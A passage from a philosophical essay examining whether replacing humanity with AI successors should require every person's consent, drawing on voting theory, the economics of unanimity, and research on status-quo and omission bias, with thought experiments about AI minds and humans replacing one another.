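The size of majority rule's advantage depends heavily on the assumption that each voter is equally likely to favour or oppose replacement, independently of the others. With 101 such voters, majority rule gives each of them about a 54 per cent chance of getting their way, and one-sided unanimity gives them almost exactly 50 per cent. With eight billion, the advantage shrinks to about four chances in a million. Real opinions do not follow this pattern. If 60 per cent of people favoured replacement, majority rule would satisfy that 60 per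 cent, while the one-sided rule would satisfy only the other 40.

Rae also made a more important assumption, that all defeats are equally bad. Under majority rule, Ruth is defeated once when she wants refusal and is replaced, and once when she wants replacement and humanity continues. Under one-sided unanimity, she is defeated three times, always when she wants replacement. The one-sided rule therefore spares her one unwanted replacement but adds two unwanted refusals. She should prefer it if she thinks being replaced against her will is more than twice as bad as being refused a replacement she wanted. Rae remarked that a conservative would probably give unwanted change more weight than unwanted stability.

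Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, set a much lower standard: whatever the pattern of opinion, at least one voter should have a better than even chance of getting their way. One-sided unanimity fails this test too. Suppose that in every case two of the three voters favour replacement, and that each voter is equally likely to be the objector. Refusal always wins, so each voter gets their way in only a third of cases. A rule that always did the opposite would give each voter their way in two thirds. Nakada and colleagues prove that if any pattern of opinion is possible, the only rules that pass are majority rules without ties, whether weighted or unweighted.

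These results also assume a long series of votes. Someone who loses a vote on roads can hope to win the next one on schools, so it makes sense for her to care about her average outcome. That reasoning applies less to a vote that might be humanity's last, because there may be no later votes to make up for a loss.

### External costs and decision costs

The best-known economic case for unanimity allows for losses of different sizes. James Buchanan, the economist who defended starting from the status quo, made it with Gordon Tullock in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a person chooses a voting rule for a group of N people without yet knowing how she will fare under it. She expects two kinds of cost.

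External costs are the losses that other people's decisions will impose on a person. Suppose any resident of a town can order road repairs at public expense. Each will order work on their own street without counting what it costs everyone else, so a resident will pay for many repairs she does not want. If two residents have to agree, they will approve fewer such repairs, and if ten have to agree, fewer still. If everyone has to agree, she can stop any repair that would leave her worse off, so her expected external costs are zero.

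Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more people have to agree, and very steeply near unanimity. If k people must agree, and C(k) and D(k) are the two costs, she should choose the k that minimises C(k) + D(k). Nothing in this calculation favours a bare majority, and Buchanan and Tullock see little reason to prefer 51 per cent to 49. In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they conclude that a rational person would always support unanimity if there were no decision costs.

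Reaching a decision takes time and effort, so under Buchanan and Tullock's model the best voting rule depends on the matter being decided. A moderate threshold is enough for mosquito control or fire safety. For decisions that take away people's established rights, they expect a person to insist on near-unanimity, because she could lose so much. Their example is a change in what an owner may build on a plot of land, which in some towns needs the consent of nearly all the neighbours. Replacement would take away every right that people have, so it seems an ideal candidate for unanimity under their model.

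This argument has a gap, however. Rae calls the three best-known voting rules "everyone", "most of us" and "anyone". The one-sided unanimity rule is an "everyone" rule for replacement but an "anyone" rule for refusal, since a single person can impose humanity's continuation on all the others. Buchanan and Tullock think the "anyone" rule has the highest external costs. So the one-sided rule eliminates the external costs of replacement but maximizes those of refusal.

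Buchanan and Tullock assume that a rational person counts the harm from failing to act. If the town leaves a smoking chimney alone, for example, the neighbours go on suffering from the smoke. But once this harm is counted, their model favours the one-sided rule only if people lose much more from an unwanted replacement than from an unwanted refusal. The arguments about consent and harm gave reasons to think that most people would. The model cannot add to those reasons because it takes the sizes of the losses as given.

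People also probably would not choose the rule in the way the model requires. Buchanan and Tullock assume that people cannot predict which side they will be on over a long series of decisions, and so do not favour rules that suit their own group. A vote on replacement is a single decision, and many people already know which side they are on. A successionist and an opponent of AI successors would probably disagree about the voting rule for the same reasons they disagree about replacement.

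Even if everyone agreed on a rule, the agreement might not mean much. Nakada and colleagues give the example of two groups who want opposite things and both support a two-thirds rule, because each believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side. Humanity's unanimous agreement to hold a referendum on replacement could rest on equally bad reasons.

Buchanan wanted unanimity mainly for the choice of rules. Vanberg (2021), in *A Square Peg in a Round Hole*, explains that people choosing a constitution would probably agree unanimously not to require unanimity for later decisions, because it is so cumbersome. They might make an exception for decisions as grave as replacement, but that exception would need its own argument.

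One possible argument against the exception is that a lower threshold would protect people almost as well. Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013), in *The Value of Formalism*, simulated the model with 100 voters in three groups: 35 who tended to gain from a proposal, 30 who were about as likely to gain as to lose, and 35 who tended to lose. Expected external costs were close to zero once passage required more than about 60 votes, because the proposal then hardly ever passed. Raising the threshold to 100 made almost no difference to these costs.

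This depends on the groups staying evenly balanced. If 95 per cent of people came to favour replacement, a rule requiring 90 per cent would let it go ahead over the objections of 400 million people. Unlike unanimity, which protects even a single objector, near-unanimity reliably protects people only while many object.

### Who can use the veto

Munger and Vanberg distinguish two complaints about unanimity. Critics say that the rule treats options unequally, which violates neutrality, and that it also treats people unequally, because those who like the status quo can impose their will on everyone else.

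The second complaint is that the one-sided rule favours voters who oppose replacement, even though it is anonymous and gives everyone the same veto. The veto is useless to a woman who wants AI successors. She can only vote for replacement and hope that eight billion other people do the same, whereas a neighbour who opposes it can block it alone. Munger and Vanberg quote McGann, a critic of supermajority rules, who wrote that under them "some voters are effectively privileged".

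Rae (1975) went further in a later essay, arguing that political decision by consent is "logically unattainable". If people disagree about a choice that must go one way or the other, some of them will live under an outcome they rejected. No voting rule can give everyone a right of consent over the future of humanity, and the one-sided rule gives that right only to people who oppose replacement. People who vote for replacement can still be overruled, so the rule can't be defended on the grounds that it overrules nobody.

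Schwartzberg bases her objection on respect. She thinks a democracy should presume that its citizens' judgments have equal merit, and that a supermajority rule breaks this presumption by letting one person's judgment count for more than another's. In 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system, which also won majorities in 77 of the province's 79 districts. It failed because the government had required 60 per cent of the vote, which in effect made each opponent's vote count for more than each supporter's.

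People often accept this bias because they want to protect vulnerable minorities. In California in 2008, 52.3 per cent of voters were enough to take away same-sex couples' right to marry, a result that makes a higher threshold look attractive. Schwartzberg replies that a higher threshold gives power to any minority, vulnerable or not. American senators used the filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill, against civil rights laws. A veto over replacement would belong equally to a villager who would lose the land she lives on and to a landlord who would lose his tenants.

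The objection's force depends on whether a plan is more like surgery or like the sisters' house. Letting a patient refuse surgery doesn't disrespect the surgeon's judgment, so the objection is fairly weak against a veto over forced sterilisation, but it is much stronger against a veto over a plan that would leave everyone's body and farmland alone.

### Buchanan's demand for a standard

Buchanan replied that critics who say a rule wrongly favours the status quo need a standard for judging that the status quo is illegitimate or that a change would be an improvement. Munger and Vanberg call this a "measuring stick". Buchanan doubted that there was one apart from people's own agreement. He once asked who he and his critic were "to impose our private values as criteria for social change".

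Many people think they have such a standard. Shiller's is the well-being of future lives. According to the Mises Institute's *Rothbard on The Calculus of Consent*, the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, who criticised a manuscript of Buchanan and Tullock's book in 1960, relied on natural rights. Philosophers who hold that a person's body belongs to her have one too. All of these standards are open to dispute, as is Buchanan's view that agreement is the only one.

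Defenders of the one-sided rule cannot easily use Buchanan's answer. If they say that forced sterilisation wrongs an unwilling person, they are relying on a standard other than agreement. If they rely on agreement alone, they lose the asymmetry, because people have not unanimously agreed to humanity's continuation either. Buchanan's scepticism is equally a reason not to call a contested replacement or a contested refusal legitimate.

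Starting from where people are, as Buchanan did, does not restore the asymmetry either. Munger and Vanberg begin their article with a remark by Clark Kerr, a president of the University of California: "The status quo is the only solution that cannot be vetoed." This is true of a tax law, which stays in force while legislators argue about it, but not of a world in which companies are already displacing people.

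Munger and Vanberg also mention a milder reading of Buchanan, in which unanimous agreement is enough to make a change legitimate but may not be necessary. This reading would bring him close to Singer's thought experiment about universal childlessness. It would not support the one-sided rule, which treats unanimity as necessary.

A somewhat better argument for the rule rests on the possibility of leaving. People often accept majority decisions in a club because they can resign. Liberty Matters (2013), an online forum on political economy, carried an essay arguing that members who give up a veto over particular changes still keep a kind of veto if they are free to exit. Munger and Vanberg add that easy exit makes any voting rule less worrying.

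People who object to replacement could not escape it by leaving, because humanity would not have ended if they could found a lasting community elsewhere. People who favor replacement could get much more of what they want under refusal than the objectors could under replacement, although they could not have a world without humans, which some of them may want. This difference is a reason to require unanimity for replacement but not for refusal, and it does not depend on which option came first.

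### Holdouts

A unanimity requirement also changes how people behave before they vote. Buchanan and Tullock observe that it gives each voter a monopoly over his own consent, which the others need.

Imagine that 100 households could build a reservoir worth one million dollars, and that each household would lose 5,000 dollars' worth of land. The losses come to 500,000 dollars, so the project could repay everyone and leave another 500,000 to share. If the organisers need all 100 households to agree, any household can refuse unless it receives its 5,000 dollars plus the whole surplus. If two households do this, the reservoir won't be built, even though it could have made everyone better off.

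Under an 80 per cent rule, the organisers could turn to another household. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, explains that this is why 80 per cent agreement is so much easier to obtain than 100. Each signature is worth less when another household's can replace it. But 20 households may lose their land without agreeing to any price.

The philosopher Brian Barry called it an offensive use of the veto when people threaten to block a project they do not really oppose in order to extract a privilege. Human replacement would create unusually large opportunities to do this. If successors could bring great wealth to the last humans, a man who did not mind being replaced could still refuse to consent until he was given a country of his own.

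The mirror-image rule would be much worse in this respect. One person could demand anything in return for letting humanity continue, and if bargaining failed, everyone would be replaced. Under the one-sided rule, people keep their lives and farmland if bargaining fails. Those who hoped for replacement don't get it, but a holdout cannot threaten anyone with extinction. This is an advantage of making refusal the default, though a majority rule would also prevent a single voter from making such threats.

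### Could anything compensate for replacement?

Buchanan also expects bargaining to make unanimity possible. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, he and Tullock say that the test of unanimous agreement is identical to a test of compensation, if compensation means whatever payment would secure a person's agreement. In their example of the smoking chimney, residents who dislike the smoke could pay a tax to help the factory's owners install a filter. If the smoke costs the residents more than the filter costs the owners, some payment would satisfy everybody.

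Many economists ask only whether the winners could compensate the losers, but Buchanan insisted that the winners must actually pay. Munger and Vanberg give two reasons for his position. Buchanan thought that people's preferences take shape only when they choose, so there is no fact about what payment would be enough until someone accepts it. He also thought that even if such a fact existed, outsiders could not know it. An economist's estimate that 5,000 dollars would satisfy a household is a guess, which the household can confirm or refute by accepting or refusing the money.

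For replacement, the difference between possible and actual payment is enormous. A civilisation of flourishing AI minds might gain so much that it could, in theory, compensate every human for almost anything. The weaker test would count that in favour of replacement even if nobody were paid. Buchanan's test would require each of eight billion people to name a price and accept it.

If replacement means killing everyone soon, the victims cannot be compensated, because they will have no use for money and no living children to leave it to. But if replacement comes through childlessness, the last humans could be compensated with long, comfortable lives. Parfit's thousand-year lives are in effect compensation of this kind, and many people might accept it.

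Others would refuse whatever they were offered. A couple who want a daughter, or a man who wants people to still speak his language in 500 years, might regard no amount of wealth or extra life as a substitute. These sincere objectors are not holdouts, because they are not bargaining, but both groups give the same answer. On Buchanan's own view, no outsider can reliably tell them apart, so a rule that let officials ignore holdouts would also let them ignore sincere objectors.

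The promised compensation would also be hard to enforce, because much of it would be care and resources that AI successors were to provide decades later. Someone who agreed at thirty would depend on that promise at eighty, when few humans were left to insist on it. A cautious person might therefore turn down an offer that she would have accepted from someone she could take to court.

### The chance that eight billion people agree

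Suppose nearly everyone has come to want replacement. Each of eight billion people has only a one in a billion chance of refusing, and they decide independently. The probability that all of them agree is

(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^8,000,000,000 ≈ e^−8 ≈ 0.00034,

or about 1 in 3,000. On average, eight people would refuse. For an even chance of unanimity, each person's probability of refusing would have to be about one in 11.5 billion. If it were one in a million, which would still be an astonishing degree of agreement, the probability of unanimity would be a decimal with more than 3,400 zeros after the point.

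People misread questions and press wrong buttons far more often than once in a billion votes. Dougherty and colleagues found that very high thresholds can block proposals that would benefit everyone, because a few voters' errors are enough to defeat them. With eight billion voters, mistakes alone would almost certainly produce a refusal, even if no one objected.

Silence would also block human replacement. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, distinguishes rules that count only the votes cast from rules that count everyone entitled to vote. If 40 members of a 100-member assembly vote for a measure, 20 vote against and 40 stay away, the measure has a majority of the votes cast but not of the members. Under the second kind of rule, staying away has the same effect as voting no. A rule that requires the agreement of every living person is of this kind, so one patient in a coma could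 prevent replacement.

The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but they listen to the same broadcasts, follow the same leaders and persuade one another. This could make complete agreement much more likely than 1 in 3,000. But it is hard to think of an influence that could bring eight billion people to the same answer and still leave their consent valid. People would also naturally doubt the count if officials announced that everyone on Earth had agreed to be replaced.

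### Arguing for a prohibition

In practice, the one-sided rule prohibits replacement. Liberty Matters' *Buchanan’s Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of unanimity. Individual unanimity allows any number of people who agree among themselves to go ahead. Collective unanimity makes an action legitimate only if the whole political community authorises it unanimously. A group of engineers could easily meet the first requirement, but the one-sided rule imposes the second on a community of eight billion, where unanimous agreement is practically impossible.

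A unanimity requirement differs in practice from a ban only if everyone might consent. Suppose twelve households share a river, and the law forbids damming it without every household's consent. The households can meet, bargain and sometimes agree, so a dam remains possible. Eight billion people cannot all agree, so requiring their unanimous consent amounts to a ban.

People who think replacement is wrong only because it violates the claims of living people still have a good reason to keep the language of consent. On their view, the living could in principle all waive those claims, and a flat prohibition would wrongly override that choice. The unanimity rule would then state the correct principle, even if nobody ever satisfies it. A prohibition more accurately expresses the view of people who think replacement would be wrong even if everyone agreed to it.

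Both groups would gain from arguing openly for a prohibition, partly because it would make objectors safer. Schwartzberg writes that supermajority rules, which papal electors were among the first to use, reduced the coercive potential of unanimity. If eight known people were blocking a future that several billion others wanted, those eight would face bribes, threats and perhaps worse. A prohibition does not depend on any particular person's answer, so nobody has a reason to threaten that person.

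A prohibition can also specify what it covers. It could forbid killing, sterilisation and the seizure of farmland while leaving people free to remain childless, and it could include an exception in case a virus was about to end humanity anyway. A unanimity rule treats all these cases alike unless someone adds the same distinctions, which would then decide most cases.

Defenders would mainly give up permanence. If a majority can pass a prohibition, a later majority can usually repeal it, and 51 per cent of people might then permit what one person could have stopped under a unanimity rule. A unanimity rule is harder to remove. Nakada and colleagues describe research on "self-stable" voting rules, which survive because no rival can win enough support under the existing rule. If changing the one-sided rule also required unanimity, one person could preserve it after everyone else had decided it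 was a mistake. Defenders could entrench a prohibition in the same way, but they would then have to explain why later opponents should need more votes to repeal it than defenders needed to pass it.

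## Whether status-quo bias explains the asymmetry

The one-sided rule strongly favours the world as it is, and critics may suspect that this is why people find it appealing. People tend to like what they already have, and nobody has ever lived in a world without humanity, so the rule could seem fair to them before they had considered any argument about consent or harm.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status-quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Under this definition, someone who prefers the present arrangement for a good reason is not biased, however strongly she prefers it. A voting rule is also not biased just because it favours the status quo, since people can choose such a rule to protect something. Critics have to show both that people favour humanity's continuation because it is the existing state of affairs and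 that this is a mistake.

People may also favour an option because it requires them to do nothing. *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (Baron and Ritov) defines omission bias as a preference for harm caused by omissions over equal or lesser harm caused by acts. Omission bias is easy to confuse with status-quo bias because keeping things as they are usually means doing nothing.

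### Choosing what is already there

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one, the student had inherited money from a great-uncle and could invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students read a neutral version, which said only that they had inherited a large sum. Others read that much of the money was already in one of the four investments, and that moving it would cost almost nothing in taxes and fees. Each student saw only one version of each question, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser could compare how often different groups chose the same option.

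| Option, out of four | Chosen when it was the status quo | Chosen when there was no status quo | Chosen when another option was the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 70% of a road safety budget on cars and 30% on highways | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| Take a college job on the East Coast | 65% | 52% | 29% |
| Invest in municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Buy a red car | 53% | 22% | 15% |

Some of the groups were small, with only 28 students answering the neutral question about the budget. But most options followed the same pattern, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a simple formula that fitted the results fairly well. If a share *n* of people choose an option in the neutral version, about 0.17 + 0.83*n* choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83*n* choose it when another option is.

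If two options would otherwise split the vote evenly, the one already in place would therefore get about 59 per cent and the other about 41. Samuelson and Zeckhauser compare this to an election with an incumbent, though they do not claim to explain real elections.

The formula also implies that unpopular options gain most from being the status quo. An option that 10 per cent of people would choose anyway rises to about 25 per cent, while one that 90 per cent would choose rises only to about 92. If a large majority would want humanity to continue after reading a neutral description of the choice, status-quo bias would add little to that majority. A neutral description is hard to imagine, though, because everyone who reads it will be human. The formula also comes from questions about budgets and cars, which are very different from a question about the end of humanity.

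People show a similar preference for things they have lived with. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60 per cent preferred what they had, as did 58 per cent of those with the cheaper, less reliable service. Fewer than 6 per cent of each group wanted the other group's service.

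Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger outside the classroom, partly because people may not notice they have a choice. This seems plausible for humanity's continuation, which few people have thought of as an option someone could refuse.

In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the original questions with Americans recruited online, 311 in one round and 316 in another a year later. They found the bias again in the questions about the safety budget, the investment and the college job. In the first round, the odds of choosing a given budget were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the current budget as when another one was. But they found little sign of the bias in the choice of a car's colour, where the original students had shown it clearly.

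Xiao and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. A buyer who wants another colour only has to tell the dealer, and she knows exactly what she will get. Someone who takes a new job may have to move house and find new friends, even if this is not stated in the question. Participants may have allowed for such difficulties, in which case part of what looks like bias is ordinary caution. Replacement would bring far greater difficulties and uncertainties than a new job. But caution probably does not explain everything, because the investment question ruled out most costs of changing and people still tended to leave the money where it was.

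### Preferring to do nothing

In almost all of these questions, people could keep the status quo by doing nothing. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) describe experiments they published in 1992 that separated the preference for the status quo from the preference for inaction. In scenarios where things would change unless somebody acted, people tended to let the change happen. When both options required action, people showed no preference for the status quo. When both led to something new, people still preferred the option that required no action. Much of what earlier researchers had called status-quo bias therefore seemed to be a preference for inaction.

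Later experiments complicated this result. Schweitzer found that people preferred the status quo even when they could not choose inaction. In their own 1994 experiments, Baron and Ritov also found a status-quo bias that did not depend on omission bias, so both biases probably exist.

Omission bias and status-quo bias would have opposite effects on people's attitudes to a replacement already under way. In the example of three companies that will displace humanity unless somebody stops them, omission bias would lead people to leave the companies alone, while status-quo bias would lead them to step in and keep a world with humans in it. A person who wants soldiers to close the companies is therefore not showing omission bias, but a government reluctant to act might be.

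Baron and Ritov also describe their earlier vaccination experiment. Participants imagined that flu would kill 10 out of every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. They said how many vaccine deaths they would tolerate before refusing to vaccinate their own child. A parent who wanted to give her child the best chance of living would accept up to nine. Most people named a much lower number. Among those who did, the average was about five, so they would leave a child at twice the risk of death to avoid giving a vaccine that might kill.

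In another study, participants read about John, a tennis player who wants his opponent Ivan to fall ill before their match and knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, Ivan chooses the dressing just before John can recommend it, and John says nothing. Ten of the 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought he behaved worse when he kept silent. Jamison and colleagues repeated this study successfully with 313 people in 2020, according to FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. But people do not always prefer omissions. In their review of the research, Baron and Ritov mention findings of an opposite bias towards action, and of a preference for whatever is normal.

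### What such results say about a moral principle

Baron and Ritov call the preference for omissions a bias because it stops people from getting the outcomes they want. This is convincing in the vaccine case. The parent wants her child to live, and the vaccine would protect the same child it puts at risk. Even someone who thinks doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it could agree that the parent should choose the smaller risk.

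The charge of status-quo bias is less convincing when different people gain and lose. A person who refuses to kill one stranger to save two may not have the goal of minimizing deaths, so her refusal need not be a failure to achieve it. Anyone who calls her refusal a bias is assuming that only outcomes matter, which no questionnaire can establish.

In the vaccine experiments, participants were much less reluctant to vaccinate when told that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. Ritov and Baron suggest that people had been counting flu deaths and vaccine deaths separately and now counted them together. But participants might also have been objecting to the deaths of children who would otherwise have lived, which the new version ruled out. If so, they cared about who would bear the harm, as defenders of consent think they should. Replacement is more like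 the original version, because the people it would kill or sterilise are not the minds that would benefit.

The experiments give good reason to distrust a bare feeling that humanity's continuation needs no justification, since people have similar feelings about electricity contracts. They weaken the argument that forced sterilisation wrongs an unwilling person much less. If governments had sterilised a tenth of the population for centuries, status-quo bias would favour sterilisation, but the argument against sterilising people without their consent would be just as strong.

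Supporters of replacement might also be biased. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that people accused of favouring the old can accuse their critics of favouring the new. The two sides need a way to find out who is biased.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test for disagreements about whether a change would have good or bad consequences. Their main example is a safe way of making people more intelligent. Some people think this would do more harm than good, perhaps because it would increase inequality or lead to deadlier weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would then be good to make people slightly less intelligent, and almost nobody thinks so. Those who object to both changes believe that human intelligence is at a level where a small move in either direction would make things worse, which could be true but would be a remarkable coincidence.

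The general test works as follows:

1. Someone thinks that changing a certain quantity would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask her about changing the same quantity in the opposite direction.
3. If she thinks this would be bad too, she has to explain why the present level cannot be improved.
4. If she can't explain it, there is reason to suspect status-quo bias.

A person who opposes changing a trait in either direction can sometimes explain why. If everyone became four inches taller, people would gain very little, and they would have to replace clothes, cars and buildings that fit their present height. Someone who opposed making humans either taller or shorter could reasonably point to these costs. The reversal test therefore challenges a person who prefers the status quo to explain her preference, but it does not prove her wrong. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias,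 and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook a way of meeting this challenge and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they think.

The reversal test does not seem very useful for replacement. It requires a quantity that could go either up or down, and the obvious one is the share of minds that are artificial. Replacement would raise that share to 100 per cent. If no AI system yet has a mind of the relevant kind, the share is now zero and cannot fall. We therefore cannot ask an opponent of replacement whether she would also object to a lower share.

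She also does not have to explain why the current share of artificial minds happens to be the best one. If artificial minds made the world worse, the best share would be zero, just as the best amount of lead in drinking water is zero. She might be wrong about artificial minds, but the reversal test cannot show that.

Measuring the number of humans instead does not help much. Replacement would reduce it from eight billion to zero, and the opposite change would be an increase. Someone who opposed both would have to explain what is so good about eight billion. But she could easily think that any number between one billion and twelve billion would be about equally good and that zero would be terrible. Replacement would also be the largest possible fall in the human population, and Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is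 more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point.

We could also apply the test to how long humanity lasts. Replacement would shorten humanity's future, and the opposite change would lengthen it. Most people who oppose replacement would presumably welcome a longer future, so they do not object to change in both directions, and the test gives no reason to suspect them of status-quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord apply their test only to consequences and leave open whether morality limits how people may bring good consequences about. Someone who defends the one-sided rule on grounds of consent is appealing to such a limit, so she does not have to believe that the present world is the best one available.

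### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord also describe a longer test, which they introduce with a story. A chemical has poisoned the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. It seems clear that people should use it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Should they put more poison in the water to prevent this?

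Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to put the poison back to stop intelligence from rising. If it is good to let intelligence rise in this way, it should also have been good to raise it had there never been any poison, because the result would have been the same. The status quo can mean either the present level of intelligence or whatever happens without intervention, and the story separates the two. Bostrom and Ord think the test also answers objections about the drawbacks and risks of change, because anyone who refuses to put the poison back has already taken these into account and decided that higher intelligence is worth having.

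We might adapt the poisoned water case to replacement. A virus makes all humans infertile. Before they die out, they create AI minds to carry on their civilisation, which even Lavazza and Vilaça would allow. A century later the virus disappears, and the AI minds could grow new humans from stored cells and then shut themselves down to make room for them. If we think they should not do this, the same reasoning implies that replacing humanity would have been good even without the virus.

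This inference does not work. In the water story, nobody has to die to bring back the old level of intelligence. In the virus story, new minds already exist when anyone considers undoing the change. We can oppose shutting them down because it would end their lives, without thinking that their world is better than a human one. If there had been no virus, we could have opposed replacing the humans for the same reason.

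### Replacing AI minds with humans

Looking at replacement from the other side is still useful. The following thought experiment uses that idea from the double reversal test, but it is not meant to show which world is better.

Imagine that eight billion conscious AI minds, with friends and plans of their own, have taken humanity's place. They took over peacefully after the last humans freely decided not to have children. Some of them now propose to switch off every AI mind and leave the planet's land and energy to a new human population, with simple machines to raise the first children. One AI mind objects. Would the plan need unanimous consent?

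A defender of the one-sided rule can say that it would also protect AI minds if they were the existing population. Her principle is then that nobody may replace an existing population without the agreement of every member. It protects humans today only because they are the ones who exist. The principle still treats replacing a population differently from letting it continue, but it treats humans and AI minds alike, so critics cannot accuse her of favouring her own species.

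Critics might still accuse the defender of favouring whoever happens to be there. To test this, suppose that the machines have kept the power stations running for centuries but have no experiences, so nothing goes well or badly for anyone. A visitor from another planet could switch them off and bring back humans. Someone with status-quo bias would be inclined to keep the machines whether or not they had experiences, since the status quo is equally old and settled in both cases. If the defender thinks that the visitor would need no machine's permission, she is protecting beings who have claims rather than the status quo as such.

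Alternatively, the defender might say that humans may have the planet back even if every AI mind objects. Her rule would then favour humans, and she would need to explain why. She cannot say that the AI minds stole the planet, because they took it over peacefully. Even if their predecessors had stolen it, AI minds created a thousand years later would have had no part in the theft. She could say that humans matter more than other beings who are just as conscious, or that she is loyal to her own kind, but then her case would no longer depend on consent alone.

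The reversed case also raises a doubt about how far the veto should extend. Suppose nearly all the AI minds decide to make no more AI minds and to raise human children who will inherit the planet, without switching anyone off. One of them objects because it wants there to be AI minds in a thousand years. Its hardware and power supply are safe, and nobody is stopping it from making a successor. Letting this one mind forbid the others' plan seems excessive. But the one-sided rule gives the same power to a human who objects when everyone else plans to have no children. Anyone who would deny this power to the AI mind should either deny it to the human too or point to a relevant difference between them.

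Everyone judging these cases now is human, which may well affect their answers. But someone who would protect AI minds from being switched off just as they would protect humans from being killed has a good reply to the charge of bias.

### Cohen on existing value

Some philosophers accept that they favour what already exists but deny that this is a mistake. G. A. Cohen argued late in his life for a conservative attitude towards valuable things. He thought that a valuable thing gives us a reason to preserve that particular thing, and not merely to maximize the total value in the world. For example, a sculptor who melted down a fine bronze statue to cast a slightly better one would have failed to appreciate the original. Cohen also thought that something could matter to a person because of her own history with it, even if a stranger would see nothing special in it. He did not extend this attitude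 to injustice, which has no value of this kind and much of which he, as a socialist, wanted to end.

Shiller argues for replacing humanity somewhat as the sculptor would replace the statue, by using the same resources to make something better. On Cohen's view, people have a reason to object even if they agree that the successors would have better lives.

Cohen's view may also change how we see some supposed cases of status-quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small German town that had to move because coal lay underneath it. Government planners suggested scores of layouts, and the residents picked one very much like the winding streets they already had. To Samuelson and Zeckhauser, this looks like bias. But the residents may have loved those streets, and on Cohen's view they could have been right to. He might have added that a copy in the next valley was not the town they loved.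 People attached to humanity could likewise feel that successors who kept up its languages and music were not the humanity they loved.

Cohen's view does not support a veto, however, because a reason to preserve something valuable can be weighed against other reasons. It might outweigh a small improvement but not a huge one, or the need to prevent a disaster. It is also a reason for everyone, like the reason to preserve a rare tree, rather than one person's claim. In the reversed case, the AI minds and their culture would already exist and be valuable, so a follower of Cohen would have a reason to keep them.

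### Nebel on rational preference

The philosopher Jacob Nebel argued in 2015 that status-quo bias can be fully rational. He uses the term more broadly than Bostrom and Ord, who define status-quo bias as a mistake.

Bostrom and Ord discuss an experiment in which researchers gave some students a decorated mug and others a large bar of Swiss chocolate, then let anyone swap. Since the gifts were assigned at random, about half of the students should have received the one they liked less. Yet about 90 per cent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students might have become fond of their gifts, and that this need not be irrational.

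Nebel considers different theories of what makes a preference rational. On subjective theories, a preference's rationality depends, roughly, on the person's own attitudes and how they fit together. He thinks a preference for what one already has cannot plausibly be irrational on such theories. On objective theories, some things are worth preferring whatever a person wants. Nebel discusses an objective theory on which it is rational to be biased towards existing things of value, much as Cohen thought.

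If Nebel is right, critics cannot refute the one-sided rule just by pointing out that its supporters prefer the status quo. But a preference can be rational without giving the person who has it any authority over others. On a subjective theory, a successionist who longs for AI minds to replace humanity may be just as rational as a neighbour who dreads it, and the theory does not settle which of them should get their way. On the objective theory, the neighbour has a reason based on humanity's value, and that reason has the same limits as Cohen's.

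Bostrom and Ord also point out that making an ethical judgement takes more than registering what one likes. People's attachments still count, because a decision that ignores them will make people unhappy. The attachment of billions of people to humanity is a very strong reason to let it continue. If only one person is attached to it, her distress matters as much as anyone else's, but she can't overrule everybody who hopes for something different.

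### Panickssery on one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar qualities. She does not claim that humans are worth more than AI minds, and she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She would not have her family killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She does not think that other people should prefer her family to their own, but she expects them to agree that everyone may prefer their own family.

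Panickssery herself says that this preference comes from biology, but being natural does not make it good. People try to overcome some of their other inborn preferences, such as a wish to hurt their rivals. Still, most people who think carefully about love for their families approve of it, and they would not approve of cruelty to rivals. Ordinary morality allows such loyalty within limits. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter when a stranger's child needs the money more, but he may not take the stranger's kidney for her.

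The family example seems to support a veto mainly because it involves force. Killing or sterilising Panickssery's relatives would wrong them even if she did not care about them. If they all freely decided to have no children and left their money to brilliant strangers, her loyalty would give her a reason to argue with them but no power to forbid it.

Loyalty to one's kind is also different from attachment to the status quo. If AI minds had already succeeded humanity, Cohen's view would give people a reason to keep them, while someone loyal to humans would want humans back. The charge of status-quo bias therefore doesn't fit Panickssery. A better objection would be that she is unfair to other kinds of mind, though she could answer that they would be equally free to prefer their own.

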